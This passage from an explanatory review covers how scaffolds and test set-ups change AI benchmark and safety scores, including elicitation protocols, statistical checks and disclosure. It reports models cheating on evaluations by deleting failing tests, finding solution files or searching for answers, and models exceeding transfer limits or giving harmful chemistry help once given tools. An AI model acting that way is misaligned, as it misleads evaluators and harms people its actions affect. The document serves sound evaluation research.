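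The pattern disappears when only fully completed tasks count. The correlation between a model's average score and the variation in its full-completion rate was 0.16. Chance probably contributes, because each system ran each task only once. With completion rates near 27%, chance alone could separate the best and worst of seven equally good scaffolds by up to about seven points on average. The 9.1-point gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is not much larger, but the 13.5-point gap for GLM-5.3 is harder to attribute to chance.

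Much smaller models can benefit even more from a suitable scaffold. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models that run on a home computer. A Gemma model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other scaffolds. In those three, it often stopped within two minutes without producing the required files. Mingbird checks the files and does not let the model finish if the checks fail. Turning off most of these checks lowered scores by 0.152 on 18 tasks not used in its design, and putting the same requirements in the prompt did not close the gap. Wang and Huang built both the scaffold and the main benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

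However, a strong model can still gain the most from a scaffold. In Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench 4 results, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 5's score by 27 points, but changed the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest model, by only 6. When Starace excluded the spoiled runs on GAIA, the strongest of Anthropic's three models also had the widest range across scaffolds on the harder questions. DeepSeek's range may be narrow because the tasks were too hard for it in any of these scaffolds, rather than because it needed little help.

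*LongHarness Bench* (2026) shows how averages can hide large effects on a strong model. It tests reasoning over long inputs and compares each model's best scaffold with a direct answer:

| Model | Direct answer | Best scaffold | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 38.5% | 38.5 | 39% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 33.0 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0% | 25.0% | 15.0 | 17% |
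| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 68.0% | 8.0 | 20% |

The weakest model gained the most points and the strongest gained the fewest. But Gemini began with about the same accuracy as GLM and gained less than half as much, so initial accuracy does not determine the benefit. Sol's failures also fell by a slightly larger percentage than Gemini's.

Sol's 8-point average gain combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. In mini-SWE-agent, its score rose from 44% to 100% on finding the odd memo in a collection, but fell from 58% to 42% on a search problem with constraints. In OpenCode, its memo score fell from 44% to 10%. For a user with the memo task, choosing between these two scaffolds would matter far more than the average suggests.

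*It's Not the Capability* (2026) more directly rejects the idea that sensitivity to scaffolding declines steadily as models improve. In its 432 runs, a leading chat model did better with a light scaffold, a leading reasoning model did better with a strict one, and a model with two billion parameters was about equally stable across all the scaffolds. The study covers too few models to establish a general rule for chat and reasoning models, but it does show that strength alone did not predict which scaffold worked best.

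Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. A scaffold can change the score most when a model solves some tasks and comes close on many others. A very weak model fails almost every task on a hard benchmark, and a very strong one solves almost every task on an easy benchmark, so the scaffold appears to make little difference to either score. As tasks get harder, the largest effect will tend to occur in stronger models. *Harness-Bench* suggests that weaker models often need more help, but a small scaffold effect on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that the effect will also be small on difficult new work.

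### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

Compute-equivalent gain offers another way to express how much a scaffold adds. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a model's score as much as the technique does. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model. The method has four steps:

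1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to reach that higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score. A scaffold that adds 5 points provides half of that gain, so its compute-equivalent gain is

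10^(5/10) = 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

The scaffold therefore improves the score on this benchmark as much as about 3.2 times the training compute would. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points on another benchmark, the same 5-point gain is equivalent to 10^0.25, or 1.8 times the compute. If the tenfold increase adds 2 points, the 5-point gain is equivalent to 10^2.5, or 316 times the compute. The last figure is so large mainly because extra training improves scores on that benchmark very little.

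By the same reasoning, a scaffold can add fewer points than it used to without having become less valuable. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. A scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 3.2 would then raise a score of 50% by 12 points, to 62%, but a score of 90% by only 4 points, to 94%.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from published results rather than new experiments. When a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it, the ratio of their training compute gave a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several kinds of task. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

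Their other estimates vary widely by task. Few-shot examples were worth more than 26 times the training compute on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, but less on other benchmarks. OpenAI's early instruction training was worth more than 3,900 times the compute on following instructions, but nothing on many other language tests. These estimates also leave out the cost of running the system. An agent called LATS was worth more than ten times the training compute on HumanEval, but cost about 80 times as much to run as the model alone.

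The result also depends on the model. Chain-of-thought prompting typically helps larger models more, and how score relates to training compute varies by model family. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the AI safety organisation SaferAI, concluded that the available data were too limited to forecast how such gains will change, and that experiments should test how well the techniques combine. A technique that helps one model may hurt its successor. Few-shot examples raised GPT-4's score on MedQA but lowered o1-preview's, so their compute-equivalent gain was above 1 for GPT-4 and below 1 for o1-preview.

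## How should an evaluator choose, tune and report a scaffold?

A technique that helps one model can hurt its successor, so an evaluator can't pick one scaffold and use it for everything. The right choice depends on the purpose of the score, and each choice hides something:

| Purpose | Scaffold | What the score hides |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models | One fixed scaffold for all of them | Whether the ranking would change in another scaffold, and what each model could do in a better one |
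| Predict how a product will work | The production scaffold, with its usual budget | How much of the result is due to the model, and how the next software update will change it |
| Estimate a maximum | The best of several scaffolds tuned for the model | How much work the score took, and how far luck decided which scaffold won |

Evaluators should grade every system the same way, whatever the purpose of the evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, makes this a fixed rule but allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks fitting it to the benchmark. It recommends a standard scaffold for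 comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing frontier capabilities.

Adding a second scaffold is the easiest way to find effects that testing with only one would miss. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at two models in each of two scaffolds, with the same task order, environment, grading script and stopping rules throughout.

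The highest score among several scaffolds tends to be too high, because luck helps decide which one wins. Suppose five scaffolds would each solve half of all tasks of some kind, and an evaluator tests each on its own sample of 100. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the five will average about 56%. Using the same 100 tasks for all five reduces this bias but does not remove it, since repeated runs still vary. The evaluator can avoid the bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

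### Two elicitation protocols, step by step

METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute summarises a checklist it uses when testing models for dangerous capabilities.

The first step is to keep development tasks separate from test tasks. METR (2024) suggests in its example protocol developing on the public part of its task suite and testing on the private part. UK AISI warns against data leakage between development and test tasks. The International Network, which refers readers to UK AISI's protocol for details, recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

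On a benchmark of 100 tasks, those percentages leave only 20 to 30 for the final score, which then has a standard error of 9 to 11 percentage points if the system solves about half of them. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share of the benchmark. An evaluator with thousands of tasks can keep most of them for the final test.

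The next step is basic elicitation, for which METR asks for at least some fine-tuning (further training) in following instructions, using tools and working independently. The scaffold should let the model reason step by step, run commands, see the output and handle tasks too long for its context window. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator should use the strongest. UK AISI treats this stage more like an experiment, with a baseline, a planned analysis and a pilot study. Its checklist also covers prompt design, tool use and agent scaffolds.

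The evaluator then runs the development tasks and reads the transcripts of the failures. METR sorts failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | On development tasks | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
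| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Find a fix that does not harm other tasks, or decide to patch each case | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluator had decided to patch it |

A spurious failure has a simple fix that works on almost any task. If it comes from the model's habits, it should also recur in the same direction and be recognisable to an attentive person without special expertise. Always giving up with most of the budget left is one example. A model that guesses its token needs too high on some tasks and too low on others has a real problem, because its errors have no consistent direction.

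The evaluator keeps tuning the scaffold on the development tasks until no spurious failures remain and the other main causes of failure have been dealt with. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, METR also allows the evaluator to stop after addressing the five most important causes. After the final run on the test tasks, someone reads every run that fell short of full marks and records why. The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

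The protocols differ most over that final run. METR repairs spurious failures even on the test tasks, because an attacker or a later developer could easily repair them too. The International Network uses the evaluation set only after tuning is complete. It advises evaluators who find a fault to document it and consider rerunning the affected tests.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks, for an uncorrected score of 40%, and 15 of its 60 failures are refusals or crashes. Counting all 15 as successes raises the score to 55%, but this assumes the model would have solved every one. If it solved them at the same rate as the other 85 tasks, it would gain about seven, for a score of 47%. Rerunning them is therefore better than counting them as successes, and publishing both the corrected and uncorrected scores lets readers see how much the score depends on the evaluator's judgement.

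METR's protocol is meant to produce one score that a developer can compare with a danger threshold. UK AISI also wants to learn which techniques work, so its researchers record negative results as well as positive ones. It also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, since a novice with one prompt and a skilled team with a multi-agent scaffold would get different results from the same model.

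Neither protocol has strong evidence behind it. METR published its guidelines before using them in a full evaluation or confirming that the types of failure they define behave as described. It hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the work within a month, and warned that misclassified failures could raise or lower the score. Separating tuning tasks from test tasks has the firmest basis, because it removes a known statistical bias.

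### Catching a false low score

UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times in a ReAct loop. Each task required the agent to find and submit a hidden piece of text called a flag. One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags and called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The refusals counted as ordinary failures in the pass rate, although they didn't show whether the model could solve the tasks.

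The researchers noticed the refusals when they read failed runs, and they used simple counts to measure how common they were. About 30% of this model's transcripts had roughly 800 messages, and nearly all the model's messages in them were apologies. The researchers also found from the counts that three other models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, so the scaffold had to keep prompting them to continue. Two reasoning models hardly used their private reasoning, even though the evaluators had set it to "high". The scaffold also did not return earlier reasoning to the models, the same omission that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

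UK AISI checked the logs for tool calls that the software could not read and found very few, which ruled out parsing errors as a major cause. This check takes little time, and without it an evaluator could mistake a formatting problem for a lack of skill.

The service that runs the model can also introduce faults. Epoch AI tested open models through several providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Some providers returned empty or shortened replies. Another never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. MiniMax, a model developer, reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench, a customer service test, between its own interface and the one many evaluators use.

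The International Network recommends comparing results on the exploratory tasks with published scores before the full run. Two to five tasks are enough to reveal a broken connection but too few to detect a ten-point drop in score, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison on the larger tuning set.

An evaluator can also spot possible faults from the pattern of results. METR expects a system to solve nearly all of the easiest tasks and fewer as difficulty rises, so failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Widely varying scores on repeated attempts at one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest a crash, an ambiguous instruction or a lucky guess.

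### Has the budget curve flattened?

A token limit can make a capable model look weak. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

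Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a token limit cuts them off first. UK AISI fits a curve in which the tokens required grow with human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens. UK AISI's rough examples rise more steeply, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, so the curve is a poor basis for setting an exact budget.

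The token limit also affects estimates of progress. For the strongest models on the cybersecurity tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon (at an 80% success rate) from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones did, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

An evaluator can draw a budget curve from a single set of runs by recording how many tokens each success took. Suppose a test of 100 tasks has a limit of 10 million tokens per task. The system solves 40 tasks within 2.5 million, 48 within 5 million and 55 within 10 million. The last doubling of the budget added seven successes, almost as many as the one before, so 55% is a lower bound. This method assumes the model would work the same way under a smaller limit, which may be false if the scaffold shows the model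 how many tokens remain.

The evaluator should also check how the 45 failed runs ended. If 30 reached the token limit, a higher limit might well raise the score. If nearly all ended with a wrong answer, a higher limit probably wouldn't help unless the scaffold made the model check its work or try again.

METR recommends a budget of at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. UK AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when extra computation no longer lets models solve harder tasks. Some tests don't need a large budget. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, perhaps because a model has little chance to check its own answers there. METR (2026) sensibly proposes that a plain score is enough when extra spending barely raises it, but that the measure must account for spending when the gains are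 still large.

### Catching a false high score

If a system scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluator has probably tuned it too closely to the development tasks. METR suggests also testing a less heavily tuned version, in case the tuning has made the system worse at new tasks. Comparing development and test scores can't detect tuning on the test tasks themselves, because both scores would then be too high. The evaluator can rule that out only with a record of who used which tasks and when.

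It is hard to prove that a model has seen a leaked answer. Long verbatim quotations from a known solution are good evidence, as is a high score after confused reasoning, but METR does not accept a high score alone as proof that a model memorised a task. Developers have a reason to dismiss their model's successes on tests of dangerous abilities, so METR's guidelines set a stricter standard for discarding a success than for repairing a failure. If a success is suspect for a reason other than memorisation, the evaluator may change the task and rerun it only if there is a clear bug or a repeated human trial shows that the task has become easier.

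Models also exploit weaknesses in the test. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The International Network lists common methods, such as searching online for answers, deleting failing tests and finding solution files left in the environment. It advises evaluators to turn off internet access when the task does not need it and to have another model search the transcripts for cheating. People should check a sample of that model's verdicts.

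A grader can reward worthless work even when the model doesn't cheat. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent downloads trade records, removes duplicates and submits a clean table. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones, because the grader checked the format and the accompanying log but not the data. The scaffold also handled retries, duplicates and submission itself. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5.

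The researchers then gave these jobs to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. The average scores of eight models now ranged from 0 to 0.974. Some models scored 0 because they collected the data but could not submit it properly, so the new test also measured how well models handled the submission format.

An evaluator can do two checks before paying for a full run. The first is to give the grader deliberately wrong answers, and the second is to replace the model with a simple script. The TAU-bench grader passed the first check, giving no credit for a wrong answer or a corrupted database entry.

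### Noise from computers and small samples

Scores can also change when the model, scaffold and tasks all stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even for a moment. The score was 6 points higher under the loosest setting, which had no limit, and the difference was statistically significant.

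Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score did not clearly change, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that amount, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. The model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, so the test had become easier.

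On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing several large software libraries. If the memory limit is tight, the run ends before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The limit can therefore change which model scores higher, even if both use the same scaffold.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends publishing both the guaranteed resources and the point at which the system stops a task. It also advises scepticism about leads under 3 points until the set-ups are known to match. That threshold comes mainly from one developer's models on one benchmark, and in a small test a much larger lead could be due to chance.

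Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in the four scaffolds supplied with TAU-bench, using 15 tasks per combination and one attempt at each task. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 27 points, or four of the 15 tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But the noise from single attempts was about as large as the spread between scaffolds, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

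Four identical scaffolds could easily produce a gap of that size. If each had a 50% chance of solving any given task, the best and worst would differ by about 27 points on average. The researchers also found that scaffolds accounted for 2.9% of the variance and models for 0.8%, and concluded that the scaffold mattered more on this set of runs. With only 180 runs, chance alone could produce average shares of up to about 1.7% for scaffolds and 1.1% for models, so this is weak evidence for their ranking.

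### A paired comparison on 100 tasks

Running both scaffolds on the same tasks makes a comparison more precise, because an unusually hard task affects both. Suppose one model attempts 100 tasks once in scaffold A and once in scaffold B:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 35 | 20 |
| A fails | 12 | 33 |

A scores 55% and B scores 47%, so A leads by 8 points. The 68 tasks on which they agree do not affect the lead. It comes from the 20 tasks that only A solved and the 12 that only B solved. With a = 20, b = 12 and n = 100, its standard error is

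√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n = √(32 − 0.64) / 100 = 0.056

or 5.6 points. The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 5.6, which runs from about −3 to 19 points. The data therefore fit a large advantage for A, no difference, or a small advantage for B. If the evaluator had treated the two scores as coming from unrelated samples, the standard error would have been 7.0 points.

An evaluator who has to pick one scaffold for the final run can reasonably pick A, since it did better and nothing favours B. But the result does not justify a published claim that A is better. If the proportions stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 190 tasks. A new experiment would need about 390 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

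Running each task several times also helps, because runs with the same setup can give different results. METR found large variation between such runs even with the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in the model's replies, set to zero. Averaging the runs reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks.

In a safety test, a developer may need to be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, METR says the developer can either run all the tasks again, with a statistical correction for looking at the results more than once, or treat the model as above the threshold.

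### What should a report disclose?

UK AISI recalls a lesson from earlier joint tests by government institutes: "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". A report therefore has to describe the method in enough detail for readers to recognise such changes:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Versions | The exact model, provider, scaffold and benchmark versions |
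| Prompts and tools | The system prompt, any examples, the tool descriptions and the format of error messages |
| Context | What the scaffold deletes, summarises or returns, including private reasoning |
| Budgets | Limits on tokens, steps, time and memory, and how many runs reached them |
| Attempts | The number of runs per task, the rule for choosing an answer, and every run excluded or repeated |
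| Cost | The total and the cost per solved task, including failed attempts |
| Tuning effort | The number of configurations tried, the tasks used for tuning and the time spent |

The International Network also asks evaluators to keep complete logs and to label each run as debugging, development or final. Those labels make it possible to check later whether the published score came from a single final run.

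Zhang and colleagues argue that agent benchmarks should require a "Harness Card" with every submission, because the scaffold is part of the experiment that produced the score. The card would cover seven areas: where the system runs, its tools, context, control loop, logging, checks and permissions. Developers could still build whatever scaffold they liked, and readers could see how two systems differed.

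A score can be misleading even when its card is complete, because a developer could try 20 scaffolds, publish only the best result and describe that scaffold perfectly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent such selection. The report should therefore include the tuning effort as well as the final settings.

Companies may object that the scaffold is a trade secret. The objection has some force, because if a product's advantage comes from how it handles context, publishing the code would give that advantage to competitors. Zhang and colleagues cite vendors' strong reasons to compete on this software as an obstacle to a common scaffold, but do not discuss whether those reasons could justify secrecy.

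Disclosing a scaffold could also be dangerous, because one that gets the most out of a model in a hacking test would be useful to hackers too. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, so publishing the scaffold might make attackers meaningfully more capable.

Both objections apply mainly to prompts and tool code. A competitor or an attacker would learn little from the token limit, the number of attempts, the cost or the number of configurations tried, and these are often the facts a reader needs most. An independent reviewer could read the sensitive parts in confidence. METR's guidelines already allow a third party to check the transcripts. In its transcript study, UK AISI withheld the model names and some task details but published the refusal rates and tool faults.

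A developer that wants to keep its scaffold secret can also run the model in a public one and publish both scores. If it publishes only the score from the secret scaffold, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues would label that score as the performance of the whole system, not of the model.

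## Does a model that tests as safe in chat stay safe inside a scaffold?

Elicitation concerns what a model can do at its best, but safety also depends on what it tends to do, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, agrees with a user who is wrong, or breaks a rule to finish a task. Although a single genuine success is enough to show that a model has a capability, a hundred refusals in one scaffold don't show that it will refuse in another.

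A scaffold can change a model's behaviour because the model responds to everything in its context window, and the scaffold determines what goes there. It may add instructions, pass on only part of a question, or offer tools where a chat window allows only a written reply. Developers can't test every case, since outsiders build most of the scaffolds their models run in. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model trained to behave well in one scaffold may therefore misbehave in another.

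### Six models in four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured this effect with six models available in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered the same questions directly and in three scaffolds. A ReAct loop gave the model a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticised the first answer, which the model could then revise once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate worker calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers.

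Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, and set 2 percentage points as the largest difference to treat as negligible. Some details changed later, including the sycophancy questions. The first set turned out to test factual knowledge, so Gringras replaced it and kept the old set as a control. The analysis covers 60,112 of 62,808 runs. Most of the excluded runs were sycophancy tests meant for Gemini 3 Pro but run on an older Gemini model by mistake.

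On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic stayed within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

"Safe" means something different on each benchmark, and so does the effect of map-reduce:

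| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Direct score | Change in map-reduce, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the true answer over common misconceptions | 83.5% | −19.3 |
| BBQ | Answering questions about people without relying on stereotypes | 90.8% | about −8 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 33.8% | +0.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones | 74.5% | +8.4 |

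The 8.4-point gain is a doubtful improvement because three-quarters of the requests in that test are harmless, so a model can score higher by refusing less often. In map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of the harmless requests, down from 57.1%, which is better. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the harmful requests, 83.2%, down from 94.4%.

The critic also caused large changes that its small average effect hides. It lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the half of BBQ passages that contain the answer to the question, and it raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points.

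The critic's instructions may explain both changes. In a follow-up, Gringras compared chains that all made four calls but used different review instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points. The strictest instructions to look for bias lowered every model's BBQ score, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Models also answered "unknown" more often when the passage contained the answer. Equally strict instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points. So the wording of the instructions mattered more than the number of calls.

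### How map-reduce changed the test

TruthfulQA, BBQ and the sycophancy test are all multiple-choice, but the workers in map-reduce rarely received the choices. Suppose a passage says that a young nurse and a retired teacher both called a help desk about a laptop, and the question asks who could not use it. The options are the nurse, the teacher and "not enough information". A worker might receive only the sub-question "Who is more likely to struggle with a laptop?" and pick the teacher because of age. The final call includes the original question and its options, but has to work from the worker's answer.

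Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to find where the options disappeared. They were present in 75 of the questions that the model was about to split, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts that reached the workers. Gringras then ran a version that gave every worker the options, on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
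|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options thus seem to explain much of the loss for most of the models, though the estimate is not exact because the new prompts also told the workers to consider the options. A smaller comparison on 50 BBQ questions supports this explanation. DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 when the workers also saw the original question, in a version built with LangChain, a common agent framework. Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause, because asking the models to reason step by step with the options in view changed scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

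The 7.3-point loss matters in practice because people who run these models in this scaffold will get worse answers. But it is weak evidence that the scaffold made the models more biased or less truthful, since the workers were answering different questions.

Gringras also tested the effect of format separately, by giving five models 220 questions both with and without answer options. Without options, measured safety was 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, while scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, were 9.2 points lower. Software read the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers, but a language model judged the free-text answers, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

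The format experiment doesn't explain the loss in map-reduce, since removing the options raised safety scores. Its models saw the whole question and could answer freely, whereas the map-reduce workers saw fragments and the final call still had to choose an option.

Question format can change which model looks safer. When questions came with answer options, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy 57.1% of the time and Opus 42.1%. Without the options, Opus resisted it 75.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 60.0%.

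### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score, but only because large changes in individual models cancelled out. These are the shares of answers that did not simply follow the user's opinion:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
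| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

One possible reason is that the models sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Llama did this on a quarter of the items and Opus on half. Opus resisted the user's view on 18.7% of the items where it did this, compared with 46.0% of the others. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the two groups of items may differ in other ways. Llama's gain may not reflect better judgement, because it agreed with the user so often in direct answers that almost any disruption would have raised its score.

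Across the whole study, the scaffold accounts for 0.5% of the variance in outcomes and the benchmark for 15.1%. The scaffold's share can be this small despite a 7.3-point loss because the average scores in the four set-ups have a standard deviation of only about 3 points. When each outcome is either safe or unsafe, that corresponds to roughly 0.5% of the variance, as in the earlier calculation for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Three of the four averages are nearly equal, and opposite effects, such as those on Opus and Llama, cancel out within them. The averages can therefore hide large differences, such as the 47.5 points between DeepSeek's best and worst set-ups on TruthfulQA.

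Gringras therefore rejects using one combined safety score to decide whether to deploy a model. Gringras estimated how reliably such a score would distinguish the models if it were based on other benchmarks and scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anything from useless to very good. Because the estimate is based on only five models, it does not prove that a combined score is worthless, but it gives developers no good reason to rely on one. Gringras recommends publishing a separate score for each benchmark in each set-up.

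The study has several other limits. Bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal of harmless requests are stand-ins for more serious risks, and Gringras did not test whether models deceive or help with weapons or hacking. Gringras was the sole author and built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded, the loss in map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small losses in the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Excluding Opus doesn't rule out subtler effects, such as prompts that happen to suit it, so an independent team should repeat the work with software built another way.

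Scoring also introduces error. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by looking for keywords. Gringras later found that this method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

The most consequential thing a model could do in any of Gringras's scaffolds was use a calculator, whereas agents can often send money or change records. A model that refuses to describe a harmful act may still carry it out.

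In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave them to five models with publicly available weights. In one version the model could only reply in text, and in another it had tools for tasks such as placing trades or retrieving patient records. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as a request for protected data or an action without the required approval.

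In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. When given tools, they made unsafe calls on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate (52%) and Command R 7B the lowest (10%), but Command R 7B seldom used tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

The requests with tools named the tools to use, so the gap between the two versions may come partly from the wording. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) avoided this problem by using identical prompts in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the limit when it could only reply in text, but with a transfer tool it broke the limit or tried to in 63% of ordinary cases. Mistral 7B never did so in ordinary cases but did in up to 76% of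 more confusing ones. Both models are old and the test covers a single task, but the Llama result suggests that having a tool can change behaviour even when the wording stays the same.

More elaborate scaffolds do not all have the same effect. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave four OpenAI models 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five scaffolds for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted it if at least one reply gave harmful help. Alone, GPT-5.2 did so on 2% of the requests. The table shows how many percentage points each scaffold added to a model's rate when the request was put plainly:

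| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Each of the 50 requests accounts for 2 percentage points, so only the larger increases are clear. GPT-5.2's rate rose to 72% in DrugAgent but did not change in STELLA. GPT-6 Luna's rate did not rise in any of the five. Testing GPT-5.2 without a scaffold, or only in STELLA, would have missed the increase in DrugAgent.

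These figures reflect the model's ability as well as its willingness to help. A reply counted only if it materially advanced the harmful request, so a scaffold that improved the model's chemistry could raise the rate even if the model refused just as often. The judges were language models, and no chemist checked whether the replies were correct. Lee and colleagues do not know which part of each scaffold caused the change.

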